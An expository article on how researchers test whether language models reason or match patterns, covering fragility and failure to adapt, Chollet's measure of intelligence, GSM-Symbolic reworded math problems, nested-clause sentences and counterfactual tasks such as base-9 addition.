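# Fragility and failure to adapt to new information as tests of what language models can do

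## What a failure to adapt is supposed to show

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write essays, pass examinations and produce working software, and researchers have long disagreed about how they do it. Some hold that the models reason. Others hold that they recombine patterns from an enormous body of human writing, and that the output looks like reasoning because that writing contains people's reasoning. A correct answer to a familiar question fits both accounts, so researchers look for cases where the accounts lead to different predictions. They often test models on something new, such as a changed rule, a familiar symbol with an unfamiliar meaning, or a software library updated after the model's training ended.

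### How a model gets its expectations

Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how language models are trained in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Software splits a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model assigns a high probability to "four" after "two plus two equals", and in computer code it treats "+" as a sign for addition. A prior is an expectation like these, formed in training, about what a word, symbol or function means. At some point, called the training cutoff, developers stop adding documents, and the weights don't reflect anything that happens later.

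A trained model can get new information in three ways. A user can put it in the prompt, for instance by pasting in a page of documentation. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the information is lost once the text is gone. Developers can also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a file viewer. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back as text, so this works only if the model makes the request. Finally, developers can train the model further on new documents (fine-tuning), which changes the weights and lasts. How well a model generalizes from new information can depend on the method. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, without tools, often generalized better from invented facts in its prompt than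 from fine-tuning on the same facts. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning did better on artificial grammars when models were tested on the grammar they had learned.

### The argument and what it needs

Descartes made an early version of this argument in 1637, writing that machines might do some things as well as people but would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that the machines did not act through understanding. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, quotes him in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The modern version has three premises.

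A system that only reuses patterns succeeds only near its training data. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the purest example, an imaginary machine now nicknamed Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. Chollet describes a more realistic system, a table that stores past situations with the right response to each and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still fail in situations far from any it had stored. The premise is useful only if testers decide how to measure "near" before the test. If they call a problem far from the training data only because the model failed it, they make the premise true by definition. The patterns must also be fairly specific, because a system that had learned a pattern as general as "do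 what the definition at the top of the page prescribes" could succeed far from its training examples.

A system that reasons is expected to apply whatever rule it is given. Failing to do so shows a lack of reasoning only if the system understood the rule and needed nothing but reasoning to get from the rule to the answer. A person who understands base 9 can still make mistakes in a long base-9 multiplication. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) raises this kind of objection, attributing GPT-4's poor results on some altered analogy problems to trouble with counting.

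The remaining premise, which connects these two to an experiment, is that new information removes the resemblance to the training data but leaves the required reasoning the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues state this outright in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They treat a task as a function evaluated under a set of background conditions, which they call a world. The default world is the one that holds in most examples in ordinary text, and a counterfactual task applies the same function in a different world. For example, 35 + 27 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9, but the method of adding by columns and carrying is the same. A model with a general procedure for addition should score about equally well in both bases, whereas a model with a procedure tailored to base 10 should score worse in base 9.

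That prediction holds only if the two versions are about equally hard and the model has understood the new condition. To test that understanding, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much simpler question under the same description of the world. For arithmetic, they ask which integer comes after a given one in base 9. The new condition has to depart from the default, but it can still appear in the training data. Base 9 arithmetic is in plenty of textbooks, so the change only reduces the task's resemblance to the training data.

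If these assumptions hold, a lower score under the new rule is evidence that the old score depended on patterns tied to the old rule. How much it depended on them is a separate question. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' ability depends "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the default conditions, which is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot reason". The stronger claim also requires assuming that a model with an ability always uses it when a prompt calls for it. Success can also be misread, because a model may do well under a supposedly new rule if the rule, or the test itself, was in its training data.

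### Fragility and failure to adapt

Let x be a problem, x′ an altered version of it, f(x) the model's answer to x, and a(x) the correct answer. Suppose the model answers the original problem correctly, so f(x) = a(x).

- The model is fragile if a(x′) = a(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The change should have made no difference, and it did.
- The model fails to adapt if a(x′) ≠ a(x) but f(x′) = f(x). The change should have made a difference, and it made none.

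A model is fragile if its total for an arithmetic story changes when the shopkeeper is renamed. It has failed to adapt if it still answers 9 to 7 + 2 after being told that "+" now means subtraction.

If it answers 4 instead, the model has abandoned the old meaning but made a mistake applying the new one, which is neither of the two failures. Most experiments report accuracy, which counts 9 and 4 as equally wrong. A drop in accuracy after a rule change is therefore not by itself evidence that the model kept using the old rule. Researchers have to look at the wrong answers to find that out. In practice, they also have to apply the definition of fragility loosely. When testers change the numbers in a word problem, the correct answer changes and only the method stays the same, so they compare accuracy over many such variants. Models that sample their output can also give different answers to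 the same prompt, which is another reason to compare rates.

The pair of definitions comes from research on image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that these networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter and too insensitive to many that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formalized both errors and found that reducing one can increase the other. They altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but classifiers made robust to small changes still labelled it 3. One such classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. The researchers altered images within that limit to change what people saw. The classifier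 agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

These were classifiers of handwritten digits, which are very different from language models, but the result is still a reason not to infer how a model will do on one test from how it did on the other. Training a model to give the same answer however a question is worded could also teach it to ignore a word that changes the correct answer.

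### A function with its arguments swapped

A software library might have a function clip(x, low, high) that limits a number to a range, so clip(15, 0, 10) returns 10. If version 2 of the library swaps the last two arguments, the same operation is written clip(15, 10, 0). Old calls still run without an error message, but they can return wrong results. If the library computes min(max(x, low), high), then in version 2 the 0 in clip(15, 0, 10) becomes the upper limit and the 10 becomes the lower limit, and the call returns 0 for any value of x.

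A model whose training ended before version 2 must use that version to limit 15 to the range from 0 to 10. It writes `clip(15, 0, 10)`. What does this mistake show?

If a model uses a library's old argument order when it has no tools and nobody has given it the new documentation, the error shows only that it lacked a fact. Nobody can deduce a new release's argument order from first principles, and an expert programmer who hadn't heard about the change would make the same mistake. Adapting means basing answers on new information once it is available, so this case doesn't test whether the model can adapt.

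If the prompt now includes the documentation for version 2 and the model still writes clip(15, 0, 10), the model had the relevant fact but followed its old habit. This is a conflict between the supplied information and a prior.

In the last variant, the function has the same documentation but a name that no library uses, say velm(x, high, low). The model has never seen velm and so has no strong prior about it, which makes this a case of plain novelty. A wrong call here points to trouble with reading or applying the definition. Programmers usually write the lower bound first, so some habit remains, and a careful tester would also rename the arguments. A model that handles velm but fails at clip can follow a definition, and its trouble with clip comes from the prior.

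Experiments support distinguishing information that conflicts with what a model has learned from information that is merely new. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt containing labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and asked them to label new ones without tools. Some prompts flipped the labels, which creates a conflict, and others replaced them with "foo" and "bar", which is close to being merely new. Answers to the flipped prompts were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0% when all the labels were flipped. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly followed the examples, and its score fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. The GPT-3 models never fell significantly below chance.

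The comparison between Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, the same models after extra training on instructions, is more informative. The extra training made the models better at using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. When every label was flipped, PaLM followed the flipped labels often enough that its accuracy against the original ones fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. A single score for "adaptability" would hide the fact that the same training can improve a model's use of new labels and weaken its ability to follow labels that contradict their usual meanings.

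The finding that larger models could override their priors comes from those older models. Small models had not caught up by late 2025. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw flipped labels on two sets of film reviews gave the flipped answer 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is about chance. The paper also emphasizes that no answers matched both the true label and the flipped label, but this was guaranteed because the two labels are opposites.

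### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Why should adaptation matter more than a high score? The main theoretical answer is Chollet's. Skill at a known task, in his view, is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can buy it. They can build the solution in, or they can supply training data until the system has met nearly every situation. A person who plays strong chess must have learned it with abilities that serve for much else, and a chess program need not have. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. For each task, schematically, a system earns the expected value of

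skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over the tasks, weighted by how much one values each.

Algorithmic information theory defines these terms exactly. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and S the shortest one that does well enough on the test. Generalization difficulty is H(S | T) / H(S), which is the amount of rewriting needed to turn the training solution into the test solution, as a share of the test solution. A fuller version adds the system's initial state to the input, so that knowledge the developer built in does not count as generalization. A program that writes code with an entire imaginary library needs only a tiny edit to handle the swapped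 arguments of clip. Passing that test would therefore show little generalization by Chollet's measure, though failing it may still reflect badly on the program.

Chollet uses "priors" for the relevant information a system has at the start, measured as a fraction between 0 and 1. A misleading habit can't make that fraction negative. If a task conflicts with such a habit, his formula can reflect the harm only indirectly, as extra experience or lost skill. The definition therefore suits tasks that are simply new better than tasks that conflict with old habits.

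Chollet also ranks kinds of generalization. Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new instances of a known task. Broad generalization extends to situations the developers did not foresee, and extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks. Fragility is a failure of local generalization. A failure to adapt can be a failure at that level or a higher one, depending on how unfamiliar the new rule is. In 2019 Chollet judged that deep learning systems generalized only locally, much like his table of stored neighbours, but he left open the possibility that later methods might do better.

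*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet claims only that defining intelligence as efficiency is useful. He built a benchmark of grid puzzles on that definition, the first in a series that has since reached ARC-AGI-3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

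### Two ends of a scale

In his own framework, Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property", whereas the argument from novelty sorts systems into two kinds. Even his table of stored neighbours generalizes a little, and it generalizes further if its measure of nearness is more abstract. There is no obvious point at which it stops matching patterns and begins to reason. Millière and Buckner take Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models and think the evidence refutes it, since the models blend patterns flexibly enough to produce new output. They add that many empiricist philosophers have considered flexible copying of abstract patterns a possible basis of intelligence.

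People may fall somewhere along the scale too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people correctly expect the soup to get warmer. When the soup is moved to the table, many fail to choose "colder". Human accuracy averaged 0.71, against 0.87 for GPT-5.2 and 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The scores alone don't establish this, and they concede that uneven performance could also come from an abstract ability that appears only sometimes. Some of their items are also ambiguous (the soup on the table might have been cold already). But the scores do weaken the argument's tacit assumption that a reasoner would still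 answer correctly when a problem's content changes but its structure stays the same.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would produce such a scale. If each token in a written solution depends only on the last few tokens, a model can learn the individual steps and string them together into solutions it has never seen, and there are vastly fewer steps than solutions. In the paper's experiments, small networks could reproduce more than 95% of the possible paths through an artificial problem after training on as little as one hundred-billionth of them. Each step is a learned pattern, and people would call the chain of steps reasoning. When the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, the model loses this advantage because it has to match the whole stretch at once.

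They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations without tools. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, and another never did. The version that wrote the equation was more accurate and learned from fewer examples, but random changes to its working harmed it more. When the researchers replaced operations in the working with random ones, with a probability of 20% at each step, it solved 333 problems and the other version solved 473. At 30%, they solved 190 and 428. The correct answers had not changed, since a solver could undo the random operation. This is fragility as defined above, except that the disturbance was in the model's working rather than the question, and the version that reasoned step by step was more fragile. The other version was normally no more accurate than a model that answered without any working, so it presumably relied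 little on its written steps, which would explain why changing them did less harm.

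## Problems reworded so that the answer should not change

The best-known tests of fragility use school mathematics. GSM8K contains more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its 1,319 test questions became a standard measure of language models, but they are public, so copies may have entered the training data (contamination). A fixed list of questions also can't show whether a model would still be right if the story in a problem were slightly different. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, turned some of the questions into templates that can produce any number of variants. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still disagree about what those scores prove.

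### Sophie's toys and Oliver's kiwis

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the reader has to find how many balls came in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. In shortened form, the template made from it looks like this:

> {name} gets out toys for her {relative}: {x} blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to {total}. How many balls came in the tube?

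The researchers gave each variable a range (5 to 100 for x, y and z) and set conditions to keep the answer a sensible whole number. A program then filled in names and numbers. They produced 50 variants of each of 100 test questions, for a total of 5,000 problems.

Another version, GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

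The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported. The models had no tools, and every prompt contained eight worked examples.

| Model (tested in 2024) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
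| Gemma2-27b-it | 92 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 10.1 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered scores only a little for the strongest models but considerably for some of the small ones. Most of that drop came from the numbers, and scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered every model's score sharply. The researchers also added two relevant clauses to the problems, which took Phi-3.5-mini from 82.1% to 44.8% and left o1-preview at 94.0%. That result doesn't bear on fragility, because a longer problem is harder.

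### Pattern matching as the explanation

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models don't reason formally. On their account, a model matches a question to similar ones from training and reproduces their steps. If a remark about some of the fruit usually calls for a subtraction in training problems, the model subtracts. They saw models treat the word "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context. They also filled the prompt with eight solved variants of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause. Accuracy barely changed for the stronger of the small models, though some weaker ones improved a lot. Eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause didn't help Llama3-8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them.

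In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the paper as support for a case he had been making since 1998. He argues that neural networks don't extrapolate reliably beyond their training data, and that AI will need symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on variables as in algebra. He pointed out that Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found similar failures with distracting text in 2017. He also concluded that nobody can build reliable agents on models if a few irrelevant words can change their answers.

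A system that miscounts kiwis when someone mentions their size is unreliable, whether or not it reasons. How unreliable it is depends on how large the effect is, and that varied widely even among models from 2024.

### How much of the drop is real

Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged the variants into 50 sets of 100 questions. The gap between a model's best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, which they found striking. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical re-analysis published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that chance alone would produce such gaps. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its number of correct answers out of N has variance Np(1 − p). For p = 0.8 and N = 100, the standard deviation is 4 points, and the highest of 50 such scores would typically beat the lowest by about 18 points,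 which is more than the gaps observed.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues rejected the premise. They argued that a student who can do every grade-school question and no high-school question will score exactly 50% on an even mixture every time. Someone who has understood a problem should also solve it again when Sophie becomes Anna, so they count any variation as evidence against understanding. This is a fair reply when only the names change. When the numbers change, a solver with a perfect method can still make arithmetic mistakes, and changing the numbers hurt performance more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people's scores vary too. They believe the variation is tiny on such easy problems, but they didn't measure it.

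The new problems also had larger numbers. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never generate the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. ICLR Blogposts measured how often two small models add correctly and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their accuracy on this one template. The estimated drop was 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, close to the 5.9 points the model actually lost across all templates, and less than one point for Llama3-8b-instruct.

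Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of its equations correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the decline, and how much they explain depends on the model.

The decline itself is open to doubt. ICLR Blogposts tested each model separately and found only three of 25 significantly worse on the new problems (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one, Llama3-8b, significantly better. Even this count is uncertain, because Apple's results list identical scores and standard deviations on the new problems for Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version, though the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b match in the same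 way. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided the problem by rerunning 20 of the open models and analysing the results with a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight showed a significant change, not including Gemma-7b. For four of the eight, the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. The researchers then varied the format of the worked examples. When Phi-2 wrote a short Python program and an interpreter did the calculations, its decline was no longer significant, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. Gemma-2b recovered when the format made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B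 were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

A test with just 100 original questions can easily miss a real loss of four or five points, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that performance stayed the same. When ICLR Blogposts compared groups of seven models together, it found weak evidence of a general decline. The re-analyses do undermine the idea that every decline has the same cause. If a calculator removes the effect, the model had worked out what to calculate, which is the part of a word problem that best qualifies as reasoning.

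### When is a clause irrelevant?

All 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause meant to be irrelevant to the answer, and the drops are too large to be explained by sampling. Critics have instead questioned the problems themselves. Apple didn't release this set, so nobody outside the company can check how many of the added clauses really were irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to rebuild Apple's 2024 test of irrelevant clauses. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 of Apple's template problems, and 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the problems with worked examples and no tools, and accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 later classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On the problems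 with those clauses, no model lost more than about two points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

One of the rejected clauses said that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which changes the score. A clause that passed offered a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer.

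The experiment indicates that the choice of questions made the difference, although the post presents the result as progress since 2024. The 2024 version of GPT-4o also had almost no trouble with the 117 clean clauses, while the 2026 model had trouble with the unsorted ones. However, a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have removed exactly those that mislead language models. When Claude Opus did the sorting, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two selections agreed poorly. It is somewhat reassuring that the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

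People also act on details they should ignore. Pupils learn that they are meant to use the numbers in a word problem, and in conversation, a speaker who mentions that some apricots are unusually small usually has a reason. If acting on such a detail showed an inability to reason, many people would fail too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore treats the models' mistakes as sensible guesses about what the questioner meant. None of these studies gave the problems to people, so neither side knows how schoolchildren would compare with the models.

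That defence doesn't explain every failure. The kiwi problem isn't ambiguous, and neither is the one in which o1-preview took 10% off a bill because prices had been lower last year. If models were only guessing at the questioner's intentions, eight solved examples should also have taught them to ignore extra details, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3 didn't learn this. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses problems built from graphs of quantities, so the graph determines which details are irrelevant. Those details still led models to choose wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Training on strongly distracting examples reduced the effect, including on problems unlike those in the training set. This counts against Apple's suggestion that the flaw is too deep for training to fix easily.

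The evidence on recent models is limited but fairly consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 can ignore a clause that is plainly irrelevant to a school problem, but they can still make mistakes when the clause might be relevant.

### The dog the cat chased

Word problems mix reading with arithmetic. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests reading alone, using sentences with clauses nested inside one another, up to six levels deep. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause. "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. To understand it, a reader pairs the last noun with the first verb and works outwards: the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed.

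There are 360 sentences and six types of question about every noun, for a total of 9,720 questions. Half of the sentences describe likely events. In the other half, the researchers gave each noun a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied." The grammar is the same in both halves, so a reader who relies on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

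Without extended reasoning or tools, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash together answered "What did X do?" correctly for 78.8% of the plausible cases and 51.2% of the implausible ones, a gap of 27.6 points. For "Who did Y to X?" the gap was 15.1 points. The overall gap was small with one or two nested clauses and exceeded nine points with six. The researchers infer that models rely more on what usually happens in the world as the grammar gets harder to follow.

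Some of the 27.6-point gap between plausible and implausible sentences may come from the materials. Many of the implausible verbs are long phrases like "took food orders from", and when several appear in a row, it's harder to see where one ends and the next begins. The researchers also checked the automatic scoring by hand only for the plausible sentences. They corrected about 1% of those scores, mostly where the program had marked correct but incomplete answers to "What did X do?" as wrong. At the same rate, uncorrected errors on the implausible sentences could account for at most about six points of the gap.

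Two question types showed little effect. The gap was 5.0 points for counting the entities in a sentence, which doesn't require matching nouns to verbs. It was 1.8 points for "What did the entity that was chased do?" In these sentences, the verb that answers this question always comes straight after "chased", so a model can find it without working out who chased whom, even though the question seems to need the full structure.

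The models did worse on plausible sentences for one type of question. When asked for the consequence of something's involvement, they answered correctly for 14.8% of plausible sentences and 20.4% of implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the chain of events described. Roughly four in five answers were wrong in both cases, so the models may also have misunderstood the question.

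Extended reasoning closed much of the gap on the easy questions, "What did X do?" and "Who did Y to X?". These are the accuracies at six nested clauses, in percent:

| Model (2025, no tools) | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 32.7 | 79.1 | 69.0 |
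| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 45.6 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 68.8 |

Claude's 38-point gap shrank to under three points when it wrote out its reasoning. It could parse the implausible sentences that way, so its lower scores without reasoning don't show that it lacked the ability.

On the counting and "entity that was chased" questions, Claude at the same depth did no better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones without reasoning, but 13 points better with it. The researchers blame overthinking for some counting errors. For example, in a sentence where a lawyer "prepared his case", the expected count was three people, but the reasoning models answered four because they included the case, which is an understandable reading. Phrases like "delivered mail" and "blared the siren" are common in the implausible sentences and could lead to the same kind of count, which may explain the new gap. Other errors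 were clearly the model's fault. Gemini gave no answer when asked who read a mailman his rights, although the grammar pointed to the teacher.

The researchers also tested eight of the sentences, with up to four nested clauses, on 24 volunteers. Plausibility helped at two depths of nesting, hurt at one and made no difference at another. Three readers per sentence are too few to support the paper's contrast between people and models.

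### Robustness is not adaptation

A model could pass all these tests and still be unable to learn a new meaning. Suppose someone adds to Oliver's problem that he uses the word "kiwi" only for full-sized fruit. The five small ones no longer count, so the correct answer becomes 185. A model that has learned to ignore remarks about size will still answer 190, which is now wrong. A model that subtracts out of habit will answer 185, but it will be right by accident, because it hasn't used the definition either.

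Every word in the GSM problems keeps its ordinary meaning. The nested sentences come a little closer to a test of new meanings because they go against what a model has learned to expect of bicycles and trains, but words such as "pedaled" still have their ordinary meanings.

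## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Changing the number base gives familiar numerals a new meaning. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Converted to base 10, the sum 27 + 62 = 100 becomes 25 + 56 = 81, which confirms the answer. A model that answers 89 has failed to adapt, and its answer contains a digit that base 9 doesn't have.

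### Eleven tasks in two versions

Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven tasks, each in its usual version and in counterfactual versions like this one. They used early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 without tools, and ran most tasks both with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. All four models are now more than three years old, so the scores don't describe current models. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent with the step-by-step phrase, except for writing programs, where the researchers didn't use it. Where they tried several altered versions of a task, the table shows one.

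| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Usual score | Altered score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predict a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Write a program | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Find a sentence's main verb and subject | English word order | Verb, object, subject | 76.0 | 70.0 | 99.0 |
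| Judge whether a conclusion follows | True premises | False premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Place three objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Directions turned 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100 |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Rotated 180° | 86.0 | 52.0 | 87.0 |
| Finger guitar chords | Standard tuning | Lowest string retuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Recall a note of a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
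| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual set-up | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Usual rules | Rule for numbers inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every altered task than on the original, but usually better than chance. The exceptions were chess, where guessing would score 50%, and the room task, where guessing would score about 17%. With the directions turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 24%, 9% and 13% of rooms, respectively.

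The size of a drop also depends on how the researchers chose the problems. For the logic task they picked 81 problems whose premises GPT-4 accepted as true and whose answers matched common sense, so a model could get the usual versions right without following the argument. The 16-point drop therefore roughly measures how much common sense had helped. GPT-4 still answered most of the altered problems correctly, but Wu and colleagues suspect that it solved some of them with a shortcut. If an altered problem only replaces "dogs" with "headphones", a model could swap the word back and solve the familiar version.

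### Did the models understand the new rule?

In the comprehension check for addition, models had to give the next number after each of 200 numbers. Half of the 200 ended in the base's highest digit, so the answer needed a carry, and half ended in 0. A model that counted in base 10 instead of base 9 would get about half right. Claude got 47.5% and PaLM-2 got 53.5%. Both scored under 1% on the base-9 sums, but they may never have understood the rule, so those scores are weak evidence of how well they can add. GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks and still got most of the sums wrong.

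Some of the other checks were easier. In the room task, the prompt gave the coordinates that stood for north, south, east and west, and the model had to state them to pass the check. GPT-4 could have earned its perfect score by copying the rule, without being able to reason with it.

### Harder or just rarer?

Base 9 might be harder than base 10. Wu and colleagues accept that they couldn't always match the difficulty of the two versions, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, recalling a tune in an unusual key may take two steps, because many musicians first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it.

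Difficulty is a poor explanation for GPT-4's addition scores. It scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six more digit symbols than base 10, but only 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 is common in computing, and the researchers think GPT-4 had seen much more of it. Carrying is also a poor explanation for the low base-9 score. Every base-9 problem involved a carry, because the researchers kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 ones, while some base-10 problems involved none. But GPT-4 got 98.2% of the base-10 sums right, so it must have handled nearly all the carries there.

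The same pattern appears in the guitar task. Of the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop D, which is a popular one. These results suggest that the models' skill depended on how often a condition appeared in their training data.

When Wu and colleagues put solved base-9 sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. The researchers emphasize that a gap remained, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10 with sixteen examples, but the improvement is just as important. The examples explained each column, and a system that could only recite base-10 sums couldn't have used that explanation. The low scores without examples therefore don't show that GPT-4 only remembered answers. Much of the original gap came from GPT-4 not using a method it could follow when shown how.

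Wu and colleagues also took GPT-4's results on longer sums as a sign of memorization. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that extra digits matter less when a model has memorized the answers. However, there are about 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so memorized answers probably don't explain the 83.4%. Independent errors in each column are enough to explain the steep fall in base 9. A solver that makes such errors and gets 38.6% of two-column sums right will get about 0.386², or 14.9%, of four-column sums right, which is close to GPT-4's 14.6%. In bases 11 and 16 the scores fell faster than this calculation predicts, so longer sums must have caused some additional trouble there.

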